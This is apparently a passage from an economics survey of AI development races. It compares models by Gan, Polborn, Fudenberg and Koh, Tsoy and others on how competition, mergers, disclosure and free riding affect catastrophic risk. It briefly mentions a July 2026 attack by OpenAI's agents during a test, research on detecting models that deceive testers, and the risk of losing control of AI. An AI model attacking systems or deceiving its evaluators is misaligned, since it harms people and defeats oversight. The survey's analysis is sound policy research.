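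### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which gave the figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan also takes the example's 40% risk under regulation, assigns it to a 12-month pause, and uses it to set how much developers learn from safety research.

Gan also sets the strength of the contest, κ, by assumption rather than measurement, choosing the value at which racing developers do best by putting 50% of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore cannot confirm that competition produces an 18-month takeoff, because it assumes one. Discounting and the hazard externality account for a hurdle of only 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the commercial prize. If developers also hurried out of national rivalry, or because each thought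 itself the safest, this method would count those motives as part of the contest.

The 25% case shows how indirect the inference is. To keep developers at a 50% share when the danger is lower, κ has to fall to about 0.01. A one-year lead then multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.1 instead of 2.5, although the market has not changed. Evidence on how much an early release helps a company keep customers could settle which value is closer to the truth.

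The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50% an equilibrium. Gan cites forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months for this period, so the problem could well arise. Keeping κ at 0.075 restores an equilibrium, in which developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the maximum share of 95%. At half the assumed safety yield, Gan found no equilibrium in which all the developers choose the same speed.

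The model fixes safety effort because a developer's payoff excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff, so a developer free to choose would move all its customers' computing power into safety research. With effort fixed, competition reduces safety only by leaving less time for it, not by shrinking the safety budget as in the 2013 model.

The ordering of the three hurdles is the most robust result. It follows from the payoffs whenever there are at least two developers who discount the future and improve their odds by finishing early. The speeds then follow the same order as long as V rises with the research share. The algebra is short enough to check by hand, but the calibration depends on code that Anthropic's Claude wrote under Gan's direction and that Gan checked.

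The finding that a common rule would greatly reduce the risk is also robust within the model. For full-speed takeoffs of 9 to 36 months, the risk stays between 4% and 10% under the rule, compared with at least 66% in a race. But this reduction requires the rule to hold for more than five years without a foreign competitor catching up. The claim that the prize causes most of the race is weaker, because it depends on the order in which the causes are removed and on how dangerous full speed is.

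### Why higher joint profit may not mean higher welfare

Gan's common rule maximizes joint profit, as a cartel's price does. It doesn't account for customers or bystanders, whose interests may conflict with each other.

Customers would get about 95% of the industry's computing power under the rule, compared with 45% in the race, but they would wait 51 months longer for the most capable systems. Gan points out that the model has no prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off.

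A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares two sources of computing power for more safety research: customers and capability research. Taking it from customers keeps new capabilities on schedule but reduces service in the meantime, while taking it from capability research maintains service but slows progress. Once development is complete, the computing power it used can go to customers, which partly makes up for the wait.

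How a regulator writes the rule also matters to customers. A limit on research shares sets when systems arrive but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on monthly risk leaves the delay uncertain. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can promise both a ceiling and a deadline only if it knows that safety research is productive enough. Better evidence on that productivity would reduce the loss to customers.

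Bystanders gain from delay if a catastrophe would harm them, and a rule that counted this harm would be stricter than Gan's. The joint-profit optimum may therefore be too slow or too fast for society.

As a rough test using Gan's figures, suppose that society loses a certain percentage of everything it has at stake, including the benefits to customers, with each month of delay. The best common rule is then to stop where V equals that percentage, instead of at the developers' own 0.25%.

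| Cost to society of a month's delay | Best research share for all developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 8.3% | 50% | 75% |

Racing speed is best for society only in the last row, where a year's delay would destroy about 63% of the value at stake. That loss seems implausibly high, so some common rule would raise expected welfare in the baseline scenario, though perhaps a much looser one than the joint-profit optimum. If full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, racing becomes best once a year's delay destroys about 19% of the value. These thresholds count only the loss of the technology's benefits in a catastrophe, and they would be higher if the catastrophe also killed people.

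## Whether more rivals always mean less safety

Results differ, in both older and recent models, on whether an extra rival reduces safety. The question matters for merger policy, because if having fewer developers made AI safer, competition agencies might have a reason to welcome mergers that they would normally oppose. In the 2013 model, adding teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private. In patent-race models, the effect of an extra rival on each firm's effort depends on whether the firm's costs are one-off or ongoing. Results from recent models differ mainly because of different assumptions about what a careless firm stands to lose.

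### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. AGI then comes sooner, and the chance of catastrophe once somebody has built it (the conditional risk) rises.

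The paper's abstract also says that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, and that above this number they expect to lose but race anyway. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Tan's players race at an expected loss for a similar reason, but Tan's model always has two players.

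An extension of the earlier speed-share model reproduces these results. It is invented here for illustration and is not the paper's own model. As before, a firm that puts a share x of its budget into speed has a chance x of causing a disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth V, and a disaster now costs every firm L, including the losers. If R is the yearly rate at which a firm would finish by putting everything into speed, and r is the rate at which firms discount the future, firm i's expected payoff is

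(R xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)V − R L Σxⱼ²) / (r + R Σxⱼ)

The numerator is the firm's expected gain per year from somebody finishing, and dividing by the denominator converts it into a present value. Suppose V and L are both 100 and r is 10%. The industry's total budget is fixed, and if all of it went into speed, AGI would take two and a half years on average.

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm when AGI arrives | Chance of disaster if every firm had ten times the resources |
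|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63 | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 15 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −12 | 28% |

The critical number in this example is 2 + V/L, or three firms. If a disaster were ten times as bad as a win is good, the critical number would be 2.1, and three firms would race at an expected loss. In the table, five firms race at an expected loss, but none wants to leave. A firm that quit while the others kept racing would double its expected loss, from about 6 to about 12 in present value, because it could no longer win but would still suffer from any disaster.

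Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but that the effect on the conditional risk changes sign at the critical number of firms. The illustration suggests why. As in a patent race, a firm that finishes now gives up its expected payoff from continuing. With two firms, that payoff is positive, and extra resources increase its value by bringing it sooner, so each firm is in less of a hurry. With five firms, continuing means an expected loss. Extra resources bring that loss closer, which gives each firm a stronger reason to finish first.

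### Four policies

According to the abstract, consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments.

Consolidation moves resources back towards safety. In the illustration, going from five firms to two lowers the risk from 27% to 23%.

In the illustration, limits on computing power delay AGI and lower the conditional risk when there are more than three firms. With one or two firms, they raise the conditional risk because the firms skimp on safety. Dziuda told the Harris School that the answer can be to limit the number of competitors and then support the rest. In the illustration, ten times the resources would raise the risk to 28% with five firms but lower it to 21% with two. The support would also bring AGI sooner, leaving governments less time to prepare.

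A firm can benefit from credibly committing to caution because its competitors respond by slowing down, but the benefit may be small. In the illustration with two firms, a firm that committed to cutting its speed share from 23% to 22% would raise its expected payoff by about 1%. If it committed to 10%, its rival would slow only from 23% to about 21.5%, and the cautious firm would lose more than 40% of its expected payoff. In Gan's calibration, with three nearly equal developers, rivals would not respond at all to a small act of restraint.

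Competitors must also believe the commitment. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* studies this problem for states that cannot directly observe whether a rival is complying. It concludes that a state cannot prove its compliance unless it can see what its own AI industry is doing, and that the threat of detection deters cheating less as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish it. A company that promises caution has a similar problem convincing its rivals.

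The fourth policy is a government-sponsored developer that puts safety first. It could win the race with a safer system and, according to the Harris School's account, could also encourage private firms to be more careful. The account also mentions that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. But a public project helps directly only if it sometimes wins. If the project had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, private firms had a 25% chance, and the project won one race in five, the overall risk would fall only to 21%, assuming the firms did not change their behaviour. To win more often, the project would need a much larger budget or would have to be less cautious.

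### Why more rivals can make a race safer

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite result. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models N players who each choose how loosely to restrain a risky technology. A looser technology is stronger, but past some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone. If F is the chance that the loosest technology in use exceeds the threshold, player i's expected payoff is

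(1 − F) × (xᵢ^α / Σxⱼ^α) × π − F

Here xᵢ measures how loose player i's technology is. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, so π is the value of the prize relative to that loss. The middle term is Tullock's formula, with the exponent r now called α.

A player who is stricter than somebody else can loosen up to that level without adding any risk, and its odds improve. In equilibrium, all the players therefore choose the same level, and the most eager one determines what it is. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because one player's restraint does nothing while the others are reckless. If α is large enough, it is the only equilibrium, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss. Otherwise there may be safer equilibria, and Polborn concentrates on the safest. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe there is

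1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

The table applies this formula with α = 3.

| Number of players | Prize worth a tenth of the loss | Prize equal to the loss | Prize worth ten times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 33% | 56% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 33% | 61% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 29% | 62% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 20% | 57% |

With more players, a slightly looser technology raises a player's chance of winning by less. If α is 3, loosening the technology by 1% raises that chance by 0.75 percentage points with two players and by 0.48 points with five. The direct loss from a catastrophe is the same for any number of players. A player with more rivals expects a smaller part of the prize, so it has less to lose by taking risks, but this matters only if the prize is large. The formula implies that adding a player raises the danger only if N(N − 1) is less than 1 + π. When the prize is worth less than the loss,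 the danger is therefore highest with two players. A single developer would be safest because it has no rivals to beat.

In the illustration with a fixed pool, as in the 2013 model, carelessness does harm only if the careless firm wins. A firm with many rivals seldom wins, so it loses little by being careless. In Polborn's model, every firm's technology is in use, and the least safe one can cause a catastrophe even if its owner loses the contest. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents during a test fits this assumption better, because the harm did not depend on OpenAI winning anything.

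Polborn also assumes that all players face the same threshold, so five equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one. If each system could fail independently, extra players would add risk even though each was more careful. A catastrophe would be about 13% likely with two systems that each had a 6.7% chance of failure, and about 20% likely with five that each had a 4.5% chance.

### When accidents cost a firm its profit

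Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a different kind of competition, in which one AI provider supplies a model to several downstream firms that use it in their own products. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation or exposes it to penalties. The agency can reduce these harms by paying for more safety training.

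The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then chooses its own safety spending and how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety data, n is the provider's, and ρ is below 1 because general data is less useful for a particular product. More data means fewer accidents that the firm has to pay for.

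A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its competitors. That business is a gain for the firm but mostly a transfer within the industry, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms whose products are close substitutes (a substitutability of 0.8, where 1 means identical), with β set at 1. It shows each firm's total level of safety data, indexed so that the level for two competing firms is 100. The figures apply when the firms do some of the safety training themselves.

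| Number of downstream firms | Level that competing firms choose | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that maximises profit plus consumers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 3 | 92 | 60 | 91 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |

However many firms there are, competition keeps safety above the level that maximises industry profit. If the downstream firms were allowed to agree on their safety spending, they would cut it. But each firm's safety level falls as more firms join, because each sells less and so saves less by avoiding accidents.

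The provider has the opposite incentive. Its safety training improves the model for every firm that uses it, so the training is worth more when there are more firms. With enough firms, the provider does all the safety training itself, and each new firm then raises overall safety. It may still do too little, because it keeps only part of what the training is worth to the firms. They would gain by jointly paying for more, but each firm negotiates with the provider separately.

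This result does not contradict the race models, for two reasons. First, Tsoy considers only smaller errors and excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency soon loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice, and it can compare that loss with the cost of more training, whereas no firm could pay for a global catastrophe or win back customers after one. Second, the competition is among the provider's customers, not among AI developers. When Tsoy sketches a market with several providers, fees fall but safety spending does not change, so the model cannot show that rivalry between developers makes them safer.

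The result holds even if consumers don't notice safety, because the downstream firms understand it and pay for it, since they bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level in the last column of the table may be too low.

### Comparing the models

| Model | What stays the same as firms join | Who bears the harm | Can buyers see safety? | Effect of more firms |
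|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The range of capability and the cost of safety | All teams, if the winner fails | No buyers | Usually less safety, but sometimes more when capability is private |
| Gan, first assumption | The industry's total hazard at a given research share | All developers | No buyers who compare safety | Faster development and more risk |
| Gan, second assumption | The hazard that each developer adds | All developers | No buyers who compare safety | Little change in speed, but more total risk |
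| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | All firms | No buyers described | More speed and more risk |
| Polborn | The prize and the loss | All players | No buyers | Less risk beyond two players, if the prize is worth less than the loss |
| Tsoy | The number of consumers | The firm that has the accident, and its consumers | Downstream firms can, but consumers need not | Safety stays above the joint-profit level, though each firm's own level falls until the provider takes over |

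The race models all leave out buyers who reward safety. The number of firms matters less than whether a firm can profit from carelessness while others bear the harm.

### What this means for mergers

Suppose two of three leading developers want to merge. In the illustration with a fixed pool, the merger lowers the risk from 25% to 23%. In Polborn's model, it raises the risk if the most eager developer fears a catastrophe more than it values the prize, and lowers the risk if the reverse is true. Polborn thinks almost everybody would fear the catastrophe more. A competition agency could not tell from market shares or prices which matters more to the developer.

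The effect of a merger also depends on which developers merge. In Polborn's model, a merger that removed the most eager developer could make everyone more careful, whereas one between two cautious developers would change only the number of players. In the 2013 model with public information, merging two laggards can be dangerous because it can narrow the gap with the leader. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5, a merger that narrowed the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.2. Buying a developer too far behind to catch up would have little effect on safety.

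Merging all developers into one appears best in most of these models, but the models include only some of the merger's effects. Even the single firm in the illustration accepts an 18% chance of disaster, because it wants the prize soon and ignores harm to outsiders. If it counted a loss ten times as large, it would accept only about a 4% chance. A regulator could use a liability rule or a safety standard to push competing firms toward lower risk without creating a monopoly.

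None of the models includes the harms that could come from a single developer's power. That developer could raise prices or withhold its best systems, and its customers would have no other supplier. One hidden fault could affect every user at once. Regulators would have no second developer to check its claims against when judging what is safe or possible, and whoever controlled the company, legally or not, would control the technology. Partly for reasons like these, a government might want to keep several suppliers even if that made AI somewhat less safe. Forethought's *Our research* includes a recommendation that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers.

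A national monopoly might not end the race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects the main contestants to be the United States and China, and argues that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If all the American developers merged and a Chinese rival remained, the race would still have two players. In Polborn's model, that is the most dangerous number when a catastrophe outweighs the prize.

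## Races that unfold over time and what rivals can see

In most of the models so far, developers cannot react to one another. When they can, a developer might hold back today because it expects its rival to hold back too, but to speed up as soon as it sees cheating. This restraint depends on what rivals can see. Yet in the 2013 model, knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, so it matters which facts developers can see and what they can do with them.

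### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions' preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The firms cannot change g.

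Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it crosses the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, which may grow the further it goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, not on how fast capability is growing, so a firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up.

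Until a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability)

Here exp means the constant e raised to the power in brackets. Progress raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Research costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the danger.

In Fudenberg and Koh's racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold, then rise with it at speed g. If they start a little above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they start far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader lets it unless keeping the lead is worth more.

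### Three levels of hazard

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose firms discount the future at 10% a year (r = 0.10), α is 0.08, β is 0.03, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5). The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If two level firms start at the threshold and pace, their profits grow by 2.5% a year and they face no danger. Each firm's future profits are then worth

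1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.075

or 13.3 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 5% a year, but a disaster may end them. With a yearly hazard of λ, racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ). Pacing together therefore beats racing together once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 2.5% a year.

A second cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down against a rival that always races. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead and at the threshold. If it paces for a short time, it avoids the hazard but gives up progress, which costs it profit at the rate (1 − g)α, or 4% a year. When the hazard exceeds 4%, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival won't, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

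| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% | 13.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10.0 | Pacing only |

The middle range exists because each firm is harmed by its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone loses 4% a year, but when both slow down, each gets back 1.5% because its rival also makes less progress. The range between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so it would disappear without that harm.

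When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh apply the two cutoffs to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 1.6%, so only pacing is possible at a hazard of 2%, where only racing was possible before. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit.

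### Why pacing needs a rival that responds

At a hazard of 3%, both firms prefer pacing together (13.3) to racing together (12.5). That preference alone does not make pacing an equilibrium, because each firm controls only its own choice. If one firm kept pacing whatever happened, the other could race and expect 15.4. The racing firm would face the same danger as in a mutual race but lose less profit to its slower rival.

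This temptation disappears if the rival sees the cheating immediately and starts to race, because cheating is then worth only 12.5. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best response to a firm that races, as long as the hazard is below the upper cutoff. One-shot models cannot include such a threat, and Tan's pre-emption comparison also takes the rival's acceleration as given.

A firm also cannot bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up. If the rival then paced too, both would be safe for good. If the rival kept racing, the leader would have given up its lead for a short period of safety, and slowing down would be worth about 1.5% less to it than racing from the start. In the middle range, the firms therefore need some reason to expect the same equilibrium,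 as in the assurance game.

Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. In the illustration with a 3% hazard, level firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they race instead, because they would lose too much growth by pausing while the danger continues. At a 5% hazard, they would wait up to about 4.6 years. Firms that postpone pacing may therefore no longer want to do it later.

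Pacing isn't always the most profitable way to cooperate, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if α is large enough, firms in the middle range can both earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own comes later. So an arrangement that suits both firms may be more dangerous than pacing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders learn late what the models can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag. During the lag, the rival can't see a new system, and the system creates neither profit nor danger.

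A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag. With a lag of one year and g at 0.5, it gains a lead equal to six months of development at full speed. Once the rival finds out and starts racing, both develop at full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster happens. A longer lag produces a larger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat.

The lag matters only between the two cutoffs, where pacing is possible up to some maximum lag. Below the lower cutoff pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff it is possible at any lag. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a hazard of 3% and compares the firms above with fiercer rivals. The difference between α and β is the same in both columns, so pacing together is still worth 13.3 and racing together is still worth 12.5.

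| | Mild rivalry (α = 0.08, β = 0.03) | Fierce rivalry (α = 0.20, β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard above which racing is no longer an equilibrium | 4% | 10% |
| Largest lead a firm at the threshold would give up to reach mutual pacing | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| Longest lag at which pacing survives | 5.2 years | 11 months |

Leads are measured in years or months of development at full speed. Fierce rivals need to see one another's progress much sooner than mild rivals do, and a fierce leader will wait only if the follower is close behind. Mild rivals also need quick information when the hazard is near the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 2.6%, for example, they can tolerate an information lag of at most about 11 months.

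Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, could track a company's unreleased systems. This proposal is close to the first step in Amodei's plan and gives that step a purpose beyond finding faults in particular models. However, the evaluators would have to tell rivals something, because a report that only the company's board could read would not shorten the lag.

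Shorter lags do not guarantee restraint. Whatever the lag, it is a Nash equilibrium for two firms that are level with each other to both race, even when the hazard is high, because if one firm slows down alone, its rival still creates the same danger. The model probably also understates the need for early information because it treats internal systems as harmless. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents showed that such systems can cause harm.

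### When stopping is final

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said this would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies two firms that can stop advancing their technology but cannot restart. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, and it ends when both firms have stopped.

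If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, as long as the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. At some level of technology, a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

Delay weakens that assurance. A firm that stops loses profit to its rival and remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. If it travels quickly enough, and a further condition on profits and hazard holds, every equilibrium ends in a stop. The firms still go past the earlier limit, by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay, because each wants the other to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

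Faster detection can also do harm here. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation before it stops itself, but if both firms wait, neither stops. This happens when trust between firms is moderate, meaning that each thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh find that shortening the detection delay can first destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early and then, once detection is fast enough, restore it. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

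The difference between the two models suggests that developers should prefer pauses they can reverse. A firm that can resume at full speed risks less by being the first to slow down. But a reversible pause needs continuous monitoring, because a developer that has kept its research teams can cheat more easily than one that has dismantled them.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the danger

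In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms that are tied and can observe each other are well placed to pace themselves. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, two states that learn they are tied cut their precautions. Each state sets its precautions only once, so it cannot later punish a rival for taking more risk.

Public information is riskier than secrecy in their model only when luck matters little. They therefore favour making capabilities public early in a new technology's development, when a state that learns it is far behind can stop taking risks, and find secrecy safer late in a race.

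They illustrate the argument with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's secret nuclear programme (low risk) | The race for intercontinental missiles (high risk) |
| Public capabilities | The space race after Sputnik (high risk) | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States, which had not treated its own programme as urgent, launched one less than four months later. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted about an arsenal that outsiders could not check. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, they had built 40.

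These cases do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case to fit each combination. The missile case also fits imperfectly. A mistaken fear of being behind cannot explain why the United States expanded its arsenal to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead.

The development of the atomic bomb illustrates how a race can change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, secrecy and spending grew. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more dangerous as luck mattered less to the outcome. Fear of a German bomb could also have increased secrecy and spending.

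### Laggards who gamble

In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two states that slowly gain knowledge about a technology. Each state can see how much knowledge the other has. In every period, a state may wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. With more knowledge, a state can deploy the same version more safely, and a state with the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

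A simplified calculation shows when a laggard would deploy early. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing to its rival anyway. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e, the enmity, then the laggard's expected loss is e if it waits and 0.11 + 0.5e if it deploys, so it deploys if enmity exceeds 0.22. If its technology were weaker and its chance of winning only 9%, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if enmity exceeded 0.55.

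The most dangerous rival is a hostile laggard with technology good enough to give it a chance. If this laggard catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk, and it may reach the safe version first by waiting. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. A weak or moderately hostile laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by deploying early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

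Stafford and colleagues also find that partial improvements in safety can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, both hold back at first in the safest equilibrium. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements would reduce the danger. Smaller ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because states may already be deploying the dangerous version.

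### What developers should reveal

Disclosure can mean showing that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace, showing how capable its systems are, or sharing how it built them.

Information about rivals' conduct is the most consistently useful kind. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on developers seeing quickly what their rivals do. The main exception is in *Racing to Ruin*, where faster confirmation encourages each firm to wait for the other. Both firms promising to stop on the same date might help, because neither would have to stop first, but each would still have to believe the other.

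Information about capability helps if developers can use it to enforce restraint, or if it shows a developer that is behind that racing is hopeless. It does harm when it reveals a close race to developers who cannot respond to one another before one of them wins. An inspector could reduce that danger by reporting only whether each developer is above or below an agreed limit, not how the developers rank. This would give less warning when a developer is approaching the limit fast.

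Sharing methods changes the gap between rivals. According to Stafford and colleagues, it can discourage a hostile rival that is close enough to gamble from doing so, but it can also make a harmless laggard dangerous. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only for some sizes of gap.

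### Two firms, fixed safety and a convenient profit function

Fudenberg and Koh chose their profit function partly for convenience. A year of progress raises profits by the same proportion at every stage, so only the safety threshold changes with time. The function also means that no firm can win the race outright. If the first firm to reach some capability gained a permanent advantage, a rival's threat to start racing would come too late. Fudenberg and Koh extend the result about threats to many other profit functions, but in all of them profits continue to flow and no firm wins outright.

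The model has only two firms. Because the hazard depends on the most capable system, a third firm that never paced would eventually overtake the other two and bring the hazard back. American companies that paced together would have this problem if a Chinese company kept racing and could catch up.

Safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A real developer could move staff and computing power from capability research to safety, which would shorten the wait. But some safety research may need the most advanced systems, in which case a pause would slow it down. The firms in the model also agree on where the threshold is. If real developers disagreed about how dangerous their systems were, a developer that believed it was pacing could look to its rival like a cheater. The rival could then carry out the threat that sustains restraint and start a race.

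The firms care only about profit. At a hazard of 2% in the illustration, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, so allowing them to coordinate would not slow them down. The chance of a disaster within ten years would still be about 18%, and people outside the industry would have no say in whether to accept that risk.

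## AI safety as a public good and free riding among developers

In the race models, a developer skimps on safety because safety work slows it down and may lose it the race. But it may also skimp because other developers' safety work protects it whether or not it does any itself. Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone, including people who did not contribute to it, and they call those who benefit without contributing free riders. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether and how this framework fits AI.

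### Three activities that count as safety investment

The precautions a developer takes with its own system, such as testing it before release or guarding it against theft, partly benefit rivals and the public, so the developer takes too few of them even without a race. Similarly, developers in Gan's calibration go faster than the common rule would allow even when a lottery awards the prize.

Once one developer publishes a safety method, such as a way to detect whether a model is deceiving its testers, the others can use it at little cost, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for the research. A developer can prevent this free riding by keeping its findings secret, but then its rivals' systems stay more dangerous than they need to be.

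When a developer deploys an AI system, users find faults that tests missed, and rivals with similar systems learn from them. The first developer to deploy bears the consequences of any accident, so each developer may prefer another to go first.

A developer in a race hurries because it gains by being early, while a free rider waits because someone else's work or experience will make its own choice cheaper or safer. A rule that delays every release restrains racers, but it doesn't solve free riding because it gives nobody a reason to pay for research that everyone can use.

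### The total, the weakest and the best contribution

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that, to supply a public good efficiently, society should keep adding units until the benefit of one more, summed over everyone who enjoys it, equals its cost. A developer acting alone stops investing in safety before that point, when its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost.

How far voluntary contributions to a public good fall short depends on how they combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the usual assumption, that the total matters, with two others. The smallest contribution sets the level for everyone under the weakest-link rule, while only the largest counts under the best-shot rule.

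In an example with three developers, each gets a benefit of 12X − X²/2 when the industry has X units of safety in total, so one more unit is worth 12 − X to each developer. Providing x units costs a developer x²/2, so its next unit costs x.

If safety depends on the developers' total effort, each developer contributes until its own marginal benefit, 12 − 3x, equals its marginal cost, x. Each therefore provides 3 units, for a total of 9. Samuelson's condition instead sets the sum of the three developers' marginal benefits equal to each developer's marginal cost, so 3(12 − 3x) = x, which gives 3.6 units each and a total of 10.8. Outside help partly displaces the developers' own effort. If a government laboratory published 3 units of research, the developers would cut their combined contribution from 9 to 6.75, and the total would rise only to 9.75.

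If the lowest contribution determines the level of safety, a developer gains nothing by contributing more than its rivals. It will match them as long as its own benefit from doing so covers the cost, which holds up to 6 units. Every common level from 0 to 6 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Because 6 is also the best level for the three developers together, they face an assurance game.

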